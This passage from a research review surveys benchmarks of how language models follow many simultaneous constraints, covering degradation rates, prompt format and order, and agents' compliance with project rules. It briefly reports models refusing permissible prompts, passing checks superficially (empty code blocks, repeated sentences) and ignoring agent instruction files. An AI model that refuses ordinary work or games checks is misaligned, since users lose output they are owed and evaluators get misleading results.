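Constraints can also depend on each other by design. *VCIFBench*, the test of video understanding, found that meeting other constraints can depend on meeting one that requires selecting the right thing. Its analysis is only diagnostic, because the test doesn't assign constraint types at random. Kutomanov objects more generally that constraints on one coherent text aren't independent.

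The clearest counterexample to near-independence is an image test in the ICML abstract, in which ten models had to select items from generated scenes under one to eight constraints. φ was 0.89, and a single factor, how accurately the model perceived the scene, explained 87.9% of the variation in which constraints failed together. In the abstract's text test, φ averaged 0.017, with 87% of pairs close to zero. With six more constraint types and one more model, the text average rose to 0.067, which is still small. Near-independence was therefore found only for particular sets of constraints and may not hold for other tasks.

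### Which constraints degrade fastest

When other constraints are added, the success rate hardly falls for some constraints and falls by more than half for others. This table compares how often the 15 models satisfied each constraint when it was the only one with how often they satisfied it on average across all prompts that contained it. The last column shows the share of the original success rate lost with each added constraint, estimated from a straight-line fit.

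| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts | Lost per added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 3.5% |
| Include a bullet list of a given length | 99% | 67% | 4.5% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 6.0% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 6.5% |
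| State the response's own word count | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| Use no word twice | 47% | 28% | 8.5% |

The success rate for including given words, the only kind of constraint in IFScale, is among those that fall least as constraints are added. Writing an exact number of paragraphs is just as easy on its own, but over the whole test models did it only half as often as they included given words. A list of twelve constraints could therefore be fairly easy or nearly impossible, depending on which types it contains. Relative to their starting level, success rates fall twice as fast for structural constraints as for lexical ones.

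Vasileva argues that compliance with some constraints degrades faster because they need attention throughout the response, while others take a single decision. To measure this, the programs also give partial credit, so a response with 48 of the required 50 words fails but scores 0.96. The difference between the partial score and the pass rate is large when models often fail narrowly. It is 50 points for using no word twice and two points for including given words. Constraints with a larger difference tended to degrade faster, with a rank correlation of −0.584 between the difference and the fitted slope.

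A constraint's success rate when it is the only one given predicts its decline almost as well, with a correlation of 0.566, so harder constraints also tend to degrade faster. The ICML abstract reported no such relationship (−0.03) and presented this as a sign of a general limit on capacity. It also reported that relational constraints degraded fastest, at 2.4 times the rate of lexical ones. Neither result held with 36 types of constraint.

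Avoiding a letter doesn't fit the explanation. It requires attention to every word, and partial and full success differ by 49 points, yet it kept 95% of its success rate with eight or more constraints. Most genuine failures came in the first fifth of the response, so models seem to break this rule early or not at all.

#### What counts as following a constraint

Some of the passes also show less ability than they appear to. One constraint requires a series of sentences whose word counts read the same forward and backward. Given a prompt for seven such sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 drafted, counted and revised, but in two of the three pairs that had to match in length, the sentences still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. In 82.4% of the responses that passed the constraint on code blocks, the blocks were empty.

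The impossible prompts show which constraints models drop when they can't meet them all. Some prompts banned a letter and also required a word that contains it. All 15 models usually included the word (73% to 100% of the time) and rarely obeyed the ban (at most 7% of the time). When a prompt both banned digits and required them, models usually obeyed the ban.

### Can planning or retrying help?

Vasileva tried three ways to raise the half-life, each on three models.

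**Planning.** One prompt told the model to plan before writing, and a control prompt of the same length did not. The per-constraint curves were almost the same. They started at 93.0% without planning and 90.2% with it, and both fell to about 67% by seven constraints. GPT-5.5's half-life was 8 in the control and 7 with planning. Two of the models always made the plan, so the similarity isn't explained by their ignoring the instruction.

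To test self-correction, each model was given its own response and asked to check and revise it. This raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's half-life also rose from 7 to 8.

In the best-of-five test, the model answered each prompt five times, and the prompt counted as passed if any answer satisfied every constraint. Claude Opus 4.6's half-life rose from 3 to 5. In practice, this method works only if the user has a program that can identify the successful answer.

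Five attempts helped much less than they would have if they were independent. A model that passes one attempt with probability p would then pass at least once in five with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. For p = 1/3, this is 87%, a gain of 54 points. Vasileva's predicted gains for the three models were 51 to 54 points, but the largest actual gains were only 22 to 24 points. The five answers were nearly always different texts, so the models were failing the same prompts with differently worded answers.

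This is direct evidence that prompts differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. If a model always passes the same third of prompts and always fails the rest, retrying doesn't help. The all-pass rate then measures how many prompts are easy for the model and is a poor guide to its chance of passing any particular one. FollowBench had similar results, with some instructions easy for GPT-4 at every level and others hard from the start.

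Half-lives can also shift between experiments. GPT-5.5 has a half-life of 7 in the main results and in the self-correction baseline, but 8 in the planning control, where it had no help. This difference of one constraint is as large as the gain from self-correction, so a change that small in a single model isn't strong evidence that an intervention works.

#### A larger output budget

DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-life changed more, rising from 3 in the main results to 5 in the planning control. Vasileva attributes this to a larger output budget (the maximum number of tokens the model may produce). The increase equals the largest gain from any of the three interventions, even though the model received no new instructions.

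The token budget also affects how the models rank. Most had 4,096 tokens for each response, but Claude Opus 4.7 had 16,384 because it needs room for reasoning. It ranked second with that budget and tenth with the smaller one. DeepSeek, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had only the smaller budget in the main results, so their half-lives may be too low, and the gap between them and Claude may be partly due to the different token limits.

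### Missing and cut-off answers

Each model was supposed to mark the beginning and end of its final answer with tags, so that the scoring programs could ignore any reasoning around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the programs scored the whole response. A model that reasons about how to avoid the letter j will probably write a j, and so fail even if its essay is correct.

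The results for many constraints suggest that DeepSeek and Kimi often produced no usable answer. These are their per-constraint rates:

| Model | 9 constraints | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.9% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The two models' scores are more likely to match because of unfinished responses than because both models reached exactly the same limit. Unfinished responses satisfy the same few constraints by default. For example, a response with no essay in it can still avoid a forbidden word. If this explains the match, the scores reflect the test's easiest constraints more than either model's ability.

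DeepSeek's overall all-pass and per-constraint rates are both 22.4%, which Vasileva cites as another sign of the same problem. The match doesn't prove that each response passed either every constraint or none, because it is partly a coincidence of weighting. A prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times in the per-constraint rate but only once in the all-pass rate, so the per-constraint rate gives more weight to the hardest prompts. If each number of constraints had equal weight, DeepSeek's per-constraint rate would be about 28%.

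Another problem is that refusals and blocked prompts are scored differently. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts that they failed, and each refusal counted against them. A safety filter blocked 340 of Claude Opus 4.7's prompts, and Vasileva left these out of its scores. This distinction is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do with a prompt it receives, but the user gets no essay in either case.

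The checking programs made mistakes too. An audit found that one misread the answers to logic puzzles, and that fixing it would raise DeepSeek's success rate on these from 15% to 59%. Vasileva corrected this error and two others before calculating the final results. A fourth error remains in the program that reads ordered lists. In a small sample of near misses, about 27% of the lists it rejected were correct.

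### Screening at twelve constraints

As the number of constraints rises, the compatibility checker rejects more and more of the random sets:

| Constraints | Share of sets rejected |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 32% |
| 6 | about 61% |
| 8 | about 82% |
| 10 | about 94% |
| 12 | about 98% |

About 24 million sets of types remain at twelve constraints, but types that combine easily with others appear in them more often. Prompts with twelve constraints therefore differ from prompts with two in their mix of types as well as their length. Harada and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only types that are easy to combine, which reduced variety.

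Vasileva found no significant difference in how hard the surviving types were individually at different numbers of constraints. The order of the constraints also made almost no difference. These checks don't show how hard the surviving types are to satisfy together. Two sets of constraints with the same average difficulty can differ greatly in how much room they leave for a good answer.

Some sets of constraints that passed the screening had no solution. The test was built from 4,470 ordinary prompts and 57 deliberately impossible ones, but the results list 444 as impossible, so about 387 must have looked possible at first. Most of these were probably among the longest lists, since the impossible prompts had more than eight constraints on average. Vasileva excluded them from the curves, but others may remain. For instance, the published list of forbidden pairs omits one that the paper itself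 uses as a contradiction: begin each sentence with the last word of the one before, and never use a word twice. Only a one-sentence response could satisfy both.

To avoid impossible prompts, *ComplexIF* has a strong model attempt each task up to eight times and keeps the task only if at least one response satisfies every constraint. CSE has no such filter, so its all-pass rate of 1.4% at twelve constraints reflects both the models' failures and an unknown number of impossible prompts. The half-lives are more reliable, because nearly all of them fall at four constraints or fewer, where screening removes at most a third of the sets.

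## The same number of rules, arranged differently

A developer who needs a model to follow 40 rules can still choose how to present them. The rules can be written as a bulleted list or a paragraph, in any order, and placed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the user's message. Each rule can cover the whole response or only part of it. The tests described so far mostly hold these choices fixed while increasing the number of rules, but several other experiments vary them.

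### Up to 160 rules for a short essay

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five of the rules appear in every prompt:

- keep the word count within a given range
- begin with a given word
- end with a given sentence
- write an exact number of paragraphs
- use no exclamation marks

Each of the other rules requires or forbids a particular word, and a program checks them all. The rules appear as markdown (simple markup for headings and bullet points), plain text, prose or a table, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for each combination, or 960 in total.

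The table averages over formats and placements, so each all-pass rate covers 160 responses. The last two columns show the per-constraint rate that would produce the all-pass rate under the product rule.

| Model | All-pass, 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | Implied per-constraint rate, 10 rules | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
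| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

No model gave a perfect response at 120 or 160 rules. At 80 rules, Gemini gave three perfect responses out of 160 and Qwen 27B gave one, although Eliav describes the result as a hard floor that every model reaches by that point.

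An all-pass score of zero is a poor measure of how well a model follows each rule, because a model that breaks a few rules in every essay gets the same score as one that ignores half of them. Under the product rule, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of essays (0.95⁸⁰).

The results at 10 to 40 rules are more informative. For Qwen 27B, the implied per-constraint rate barely changes, so compounding alone could explain the fall. For the other four models, the rate declines even though the mix of rules should be getting easier, because the five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder, make up half of a ten-rule prompt but only an eighth of a forty-rule prompt. This change in the mix is also why the paper uses the all-pass rate as its main measure.

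#### Is there room for the words?

Eliav also checked the five fixed rules on their own and found that the pass rate hit the same floor by 80 rules. Compounding can't easily explain this, because a model that followed each of the five rules 80% of the time would still pass all five in about a third of its essays. Either the models were breaking several of the fixed rules very often, or one of the rules had become almost impossible to follow.

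The word-count range is an obvious candidate explanation. The paper doesn't state the range or how many of the word rules are requirements rather than bans. If half are requirements and the essay has 250 words, about one word in seven would have to come from the list at 80 rules, and nearly one in three at 160. The higher density is about where o3's IFScale reports became incoherent. A model could make room by writing a longer essay, but that would break the word-count rule. If this explanation is right, allowing a longer essay would have moved the floor to a higher number of rules. The paper doesn't break down failures by fixed rule, so the explanation remains a guess.

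### Format and placement

Every all-pass rate is near zero at 80 rules and above, too low to show whether one format works better, so Eliav compares per-constraint rates. Markdown and plain text usually came within about two percentage points of each other, and neither was consistently better. Qwen 35B was the clearest exception, doing better with plain text at five of the six rule counts and by 4.8 points at 160 rules.

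Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell more with other formats. At 40 rules, its per-constraint rate was 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text. At 80 rules, it was 10.7 points lower with prose and 15.0 points lower with a table, while every other model's rate changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Eliav read the affected responses and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like Gemini's internal check of the rules. As with the unfinished IFScale reports, the score counts both broken rules and missing answers.

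Placement mattered about as much as format, but the better place depended on the model. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had these effects on the per-constraint rate:

| Model | Change |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 points |

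Eliav treats all of these differences except Sonnet's as statistically reliable, which is doubtful for the smallest. Each placement has only 80 responses at 160 rules, so one response that fails every rule lowers the average by 1.25 points. Two such responses could produce Qwen 27B's gap. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to exclude this only if they were calculated by treating each of the 12,800 rule checks as separate evidence, although checks on the same essay often fail together. Gemini's gap would take at least seven such responses, and its missing essays could account for some of them.

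Eliav also fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate the number of rules at which its performance begins to decline. For Claude Haiku, this was about 98 rules in the system prompt and 104 in the user's message. For Gemini, it was 82 in the system prompt and only 46 in the user's message. A developer who measured Gemini's limit in the system prompt and then moved the rules to the user's message could find that the limit had dropped by almost half.

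### Rules for a section and rules for the whole response

In most of these tests, every constraint applies to the entire response. LIFT-Bench, the test by Goldstein and colleagues, also has prompts in which each constraint applies to one section of a document. A constraint's scope is the part of the response it covers. Density is the number of constraints that apply to the same piece of text, so 40 constraints spread evenly over ten sections have a density of four.

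One prompt asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships with three sections. The history section must explain the event's origins and significance, be in German, and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A program checks only that section for the word, and an English introduction wouldn't break the rule about German. The German word for "tournament" is "Turnier", so the model has to work an English word into German text at least three times. Prompts like this can occur because they are generated automatically, with no step that checks all of a prompt's constraints against each other.

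Goldstein and colleagues made eight sets of these section-based prompts, with short or long documents and four levels of density. At the highest level, a section can have up to four constraints that a program checks and up to four that a judge model checks. Two other sets have no outline, and all their constraints apply to the whole response. The score is a weighted per-constraint rate, with 10% of the weight on following the outline where there is one.

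The table shows average scores for nine of the 17 models tested. The last column shows how much a section's score changes when constraints are added to other sections.

| Model | Rules for sections | Rules for the whole response | Change per step of added rules elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | −0.7% |
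| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | −1.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | −1.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | −5.5% |

#### Why did GPT-5.5 drop from 0.96 to 0.71?

The number of constraints can't explain why models do worse when the rules cover the whole response, because those prompts have about a tenth as many constraints as the others. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse on those with whole-response rules.

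Constraint density doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 and 0.91 on the two densest sets of section-based prompts, where a section can have up to eight constraints. It scored 0.71 on the easier set of whole-response prompts, which have at most six. With a maximum of ten, its score was almost the same, at 0.72.

A likelier reason is that some constraints, such as a ban on commas, get harder to follow when they cover more text. One LIFT-Bench constraint requires the word "cards" to appear three to six times. This is simple in a single paragraph, but a long article about a painting of dogs playing poker could easily use the word more than six times.

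However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scope. The section-based prompts list their constraints as bullet points under each heading, while the others run them together in prose. Eliav found that this kind of difference hardly matters for most models but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 18 points at 40 rules. The outline may also help by giving the model a structure for its answer.

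The ranking also changes when the rules cover the whole response. Among the nine models in the table, GPT-5.5 falls from first to fifth and Qwen3.8 rises from seventh to third. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly lead on these prompts, but the next four models are within 0.02 of each other and have margins of error of 0.03 or more, so their order is unreliable. GPT-5 nano matches GPT-5.5 on whole-response prompts despite scoring 37 points lower on section-based ones. Its section-based score is low because those prompts contain so many constraints. When both kinds of prompt had ten or fewer, it also did worse with whole-response rules.

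Training on one arrangement carries over only partly to the other. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on prompts of the same design. Training on section-based prompts alone raised its score on whole-response prompts from 0.60 to 0.81, while training on both kinds raised it to 0.90. Training on whole-response prompts alone raised its section-based score from 0.69 to 0.80, compared with 0.92 after training on both.

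#### Rules elsewhere in the document

Scoping also lets researchers add constraints without changing the demands on a particular piece of text. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints but came from documents with different total numbers of constraints. They fitted a straight line across the four density levels, separately for short and long documents, and averaged the slopes.

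GPT-5.5 lost 1.5% per step and GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%, or about 4.5% and 16.5% over the three steps from the lightest level to the heaviest. A rule about a table in section four can't directly conflict with one about the language of section one, so this loss probably comes from having more to keep track of. In CSE, every constraint covers the same text, so this effect is hard to separate from constraints interfering with each other.

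The effect is small for the strongest models and slightly positive for Kimi K3 in long documents. Some estimates also vary with document length. Claude Fable 5 lost 3.5% per step in short documents and nothing in long ones, so its average of 1.7% doesn't describe either case well.

#### A lenient judge

Programs check constraints such as language and word counts, but a judge model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, checks whether a section covers the required content. Goldstein and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels for 305 cases and found an F1 score of 0.73, averaged over satisfied and violated constraints. The judge wrongly rejected 6 of the 227 satisfied constraints and wrongly accepted 45 of the 78 violated ones.

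A judge this lenient makes models look more alike. If the same error rates applied throughout, a true gap of ten points on judged constraints would appear as about four. The real distortion may be smaller, because the sample was chosen partly on an earlier judge's verdicts and may contain more hard cases than usual.

Scope affects the judge as well as the models. When the same judge read the full prompt and the complete response, it caught only 10 of the 78 violations. It may miss more violations on whole-response prompts because it has no single section to focus on. Those scores would then be too high, and the true gap between the two arrangements would be larger than the published one.

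### Does it help to put a rule first?

An instruction's position in the list seems to matter in some tests and not in others. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured this effect in IFScale by dividing the share of words that a model missed in the last third of the list by the share it missed in the first third. The ratio was close to 1 on short lists, peaked at around 150 to 200 words and declined beyond 300. They concluded that putting important instructions first becomes less effective on very long lists.

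The ratio declines partly for arithmetic reasons. Llama 4 Scout missed 93% of the words on a list of 500, so its ratio could not have been higher than 1.25, even if it had missed every word in the last two thirds. The difference between the two miss rates is another way to compare them. The estimates below assume that the middle third's miss rate is halfway between the other two.

| Model | Ratio, 250 words | Ratio, 500 words | Difference, 250 words | Difference, 500 words |
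|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 2.33 | 1.69 | 2 points | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.67 | 1.78 | 8 points | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 13 points | 13 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.15 | 1.05 | 13 points | 5 points |

By this measure, being near the top of the list made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to miss a word, and this effect was stronger with 500 required words than with 250. For strong models, the ratios for shorter lists are unreliable because they depend on very few misses. With 100 required words, o3 missed only nine across all five reports.

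One possible cause, specific to this task, is that the model works through the list roughly in order as it writes and finishes the report before reaching the end of the list. A ban on commas applies to the whole text, so there is less reason to expect the same bias there.

#### Opposite biases in the same models

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a test with 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and memos. Each prompt has 1 to 20 constraints from a set of 21, such as a given tone or short paragraphs. The constraints are sampled so that each appears about equally often in every position.

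Models from the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families followed earlier constraints more often, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed later ones more often. Purpura and colleagues suggest the difference may come from the models' architecture, but they can't check this for the closed models.

IFScale provides evidence against a fixed trait of this kind. It also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found the opposite bias in both. With 100 required words, each model missed words in the last third of the list about 2.7 times as often as words in the first third.

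Part of the bias toward earlier constraints in MOSAIC may come from how it averages its results. The rate for position 1 covers prompts of every length, while the rate for position 20 covers only those with 20 constraints. If a model does worse on longer lists, later positions will look worse even when order makes no difference. This effect can't explain a bias toward later constraints and would tend to hide one. Only about 200 prompts have a twentieth constraint, so the sharp drop that Claude and Gemini show between positions 19 and 20 could also be largely noise.

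#### Which rules get in each other's way

MOSAIC also measures which constraints tend to succeed or fail together. The clearest conflict is between using given keywords and keeping the text easy to read, measured by a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences. The correlation was −0.278 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.320 for Mixtral. Product keywords are often long, so including them makes the text score as harder to read. CSE had almost no conflicts like this.

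Some of MOSAIC's stronger correlations have little practical importance. For DeepSeek-R1 8B, the correlation between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language was 0.866, but the model satisfied each constraint more than 99.8% of the time. Each constraint appears in about 2,000 prompts, so the correlation is based on only a few failures. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation between starting with a special marker and answering in JSON was −0.531, but the model satisfied both at least 99.6% of the time.

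#### Hardest first

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested whether it helps to sort constraints by difficulty. They took 2,000 prompts with seven program-checked constraints, measured how often models satisfied each type, and put each prompt's constraints into 12 different orders. They describe an order by comparing every pair of constraints in it:

order index = (C − D) / (C + D)

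C is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, and D is the number with the easier one first. An index of 1 means the constraints run from hardest to easiest, and −1 means the reverse. With three constraints ordered from hardest to easiest, swapping the two hardest gives C = 2 and D = 1, for an index of 1/3.

With all seven constraints in a single prompt, Llama 3 8B met 53.3% of them when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. Three samples of mixed orders with the same index differed by only 1.4 points, so the gain is probably real. Its practical effect was small, since the share of responses that met all seven constraints rose only from 2.0% to 3.5% (from 39 to 70 of 2,000). Qwen2.5-7B gained about five points, and order made a clear difference for the much larger Llama 3 70B only with nine constraints.

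Zeng and colleagues found a much larger gain in a second setup, in which the user sets the task and then adds one constraint per message. A program checks only the final version. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Length constraints were the hardest, and content constraints, such as including a postscript, were the easiest.

| Constraints | Single prompt, easiest first | Single prompt, hardest first | One per message, easiest first | One per message, hardest first |
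|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Response language | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |
| All groups | 53.3% | 61.0% | 44.5% | 70.7% |

Putting the hardest constraints first helps in both setups, but for different reasons. In a single prompt, the model followed both length and content constraints better when they came near the beginning. With one constraint per message, it followed both better near the end, and compliance with content constraints fell sharply when they came first. The model probably dropped the required postscript while rewriting the text to meet later requests. With separate messages, hardest-first order helps mainly because it puts the easy constraints last, and compliance with those would fall further if they came early.

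Zeng and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the response, and found that the constraints had the most influence when the hardest came first. This fits the results for a single prompt, but it doesn't show why the order has that effect.

#### Why CSE found almost nothing

Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every CSE prompt and found little correlation between a constraint's position and whether the model satisfied it. The average absolute correlation was 0.029, and the direction was inconsistent.

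This is less of a contradiction than it seems. With eight constraints and a success rate of about 41%, a correlation of 0.029 corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points between the first and last positions. The result therefore rules out a large general effect but is consistent with one about half the size of Llama 3 8B's gain from sorting.

Averaging over models may also hide larger effects, since in MOSAIC some models favored early constraints while others favored late ones. Averaging over types of constraint can hide them too. In a single prompt, moving the response language constraint from near the end to near the beginning raised Llama 3 8B's success rate by 39 points, while moving the length constraint the same way raised it by less than three. CSE's lists are also far shorter than those on which IFScale found a clear bias.

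Shuffling is still the right choice for testing how performance falls as constraints are added. If a tester always puts the newest constraint at the end, its position changes along with the number of constraints. If a model follows early constraints more reliably, its performance will then fall partly because each new constraint is in the worst position.

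## Constraints in working prompts and long conversations

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so they could choose the constraints and control how many there were. Working prompts are less orderly. A company that runs an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) may give it several pages of rules, exceptions and tool descriptions. In a chat, a user may ask for short answers in the first message and still expect them in the thirtieth.

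### AgentIF: prompts from 50 agents

In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty came from GitHub, including that of the coding tool Cursor, and ten from industrial applications. GPT-4o wrote about 20 user requests for each agent. After filtering, annotators rewrote the remaining requests to match real use. Joining each request to its agent's system prompt gave 707 test prompts, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

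Each constraint has a type (what it concerns) and a presentation (how the prompt conveys it). The table shows how often o1-mini, the best of the 15 models on this measure, satisfied each kind of constraint.

| Kind of constraint | Example | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Type** | | |
| Formatting | Put filenames in backticks | 66.1% |
| Semantic | Use language that children understand | 59.1% |
| Tool | Call only functions from a given set | 43.2% |
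| **Presentation** | | |
| Stated outright | Include the keyword "paper" | 59.8% |
| Conditional | If the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword "paper" | 37.5% |
| Shown by example | Match the structure of the sample answers | 80.8% |

A script checks the simple constraints, and GPT-4o judges those that depend on meaning. Some constraints need both. To check an abstract's minimum length, for example, a model finds the abstract and a script counts its words. A conditional constraint counts only if its condition applies.

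o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of individual constraints. GPT-4o satisfied 58.5%, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. QwQ-32B had the best all-pass rate, fully following 27.2% of the prompts. These models are old, but progress since then looks modest. In 2026, Ren and colleagues reported an AgentIF score of 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. This is presumably also a per-constraint rate, because their score for GPT-4o is the same 58.5%.

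Models break conditional constraints either because they misjudge whether the condition applies or because they fail to follow the constraint itself. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the constraints always applied, and ran the prompts again. The models now complied in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that they had misjudged whether the condition applied. In the remaining cases, they still failed to follow the constraint.

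The product rule badly underestimates o1-mini's all-pass rate. With 11.9 constraints and a 59.8% success rate on each, it predicts about 0.2%, but the actual rate was 26.9%. Some conditional constraints drop out of the scoring, so the real number of constraints is lower than 11.9. The prompts must also differ enormously in difficulty, with o1-mini meeting every constraint in many of them and breaking most of the constraints in others.

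The constraints are also harder to count in prompts like these, because about a quarter of the prompts contain rules about other rules, such as which of several formats to use or which requirement takes priority. If a prompt lists four formats and tells the model to pick one, the answer has to satisfy only one of the four constraints listed.

### Is it the number of constraints that does the damage?

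Qi and colleagues also grouped the prompts by length and by number of constraints. Success rates generally fell as either increased, and every model's all-pass rate was close to zero on prompts longer than 6,000 words. The researchers advise developers to avoid instructions this long and to consider splitting the task into smaller ones.

These curves are observational because AgentIF compares different tasks that happen to have different numbers of constraints, whereas ManyIFEval adds constraints to a fixed task. An agent with a long prompt may also have more tools, a harder task and more exceptions to its rules.

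The share of constraints a model follows can fall as prompts get longer just because the mix of constraints changes. Suppose a model follows 43% of tool constraints and 60% of all others, however many constraints the prompt contains. If one constraint in ten concerns tools in short prompts and six in ten do in long ones, the share it follows falls from 58% to 50%.

The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of prompts suggests, because about 14 prompts share each system prompt, which contains most of their words and constraints. The group above 6,000 words may therefore represent only a few agents. Few coding projects have agent instructions that long. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median project's instructions run to 818 words, and only a tenth of projects exceed 3,010.

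In McMillan's experiment with Claude Code, the length of the instruction file had no detectable effect on compliance with the one rule tested, but the coding task had a large effect. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when building an analytics page but only 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. If projects with long instruction files also did more reworking of old code, a survey of them would show compliance falling with length, even if length was not the cause.

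### Rules that a model would have followed anyway

*Harness-IF*, the test of rules for coding agents, covers more recent models. Each of its 60 tasks comes with 25 to 35 rules, about 17 of which get a clear pass or fail in each run. A model can satisfy a rule just because it would have behaved that way without being told. This problem affects every degradation curve, and *Harness-IF* also addresses it.

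To identify rules that go against default behavior, the researchers ran tasks without the rule on nine models and looked at what at least five of them did. They have this evidence for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. The labels for the rest come from earlier curation or have no clear origin. All 12 models in the main test were less accurate on rules that go against default behavior than they were overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points and an average of 5.8.

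The overall figure understates the contrast because about 52% of its verdicts come from rules that oppose default behavior. The average gap between these rules and the rest is about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.7 followed about 79% of the rules that oppose default behavior and about 94% of the others. A tester who lengthens a prompt with the easier rules could therefore get a nearly flat curve from a model that does much worse with the harder ones.

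A judge model, GPT-5.2, contributed to 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two models agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. Verdicts this unreliable can rank models whose scores are within 14 points of each other only very roughly. The evidence for the effect of default behavior is stronger, because the gap grows to 13 points when only program checks count.

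### What agents did in real projects

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied agents' existing work instead of setting tasks. They compared 621 versions of the instruction files in 268 software projects with 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that agents had made while those files were in force. The files contained 24 instructions each on average. For many of these, such as requirements to run a check, the code doesn't show whether the agent complied.

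A language model wrote scripts to test the instructions that do leave a trace, and 2,053 of those instructions applied to at least one commit. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were close to that. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, which makes such extreme results likely. But even among instructions with at least five, agents followed 86% either every time or never.

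Some of this split may come from the scripts. Voria and colleagues checked 94 of them by hand and found that only 67 tested the instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. A script like that rejects nearly every commit, which makes it look as if agents always ignore the instruction. Other errors overstate compliance, because the scripts check whole files and can count code that already followed the instruction before the agent's changes.

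If the split is mostly real, whether an agent follows an instruction in a 24-instruction file depends more on the instruction itself than on how many there are, as it did for GPT-4 on FollowBench.

### Finding a constraint and carrying it out

In a conversation, the model may have to look back through many messages to find its instructions. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 71 chats of up to 20 turns, in which a user asks questions about a set of images. Between questions, the user adds constraints on all later answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S or using at most four sentences. Each chat has at most one constraint from each of six categories, and a program checks them all.

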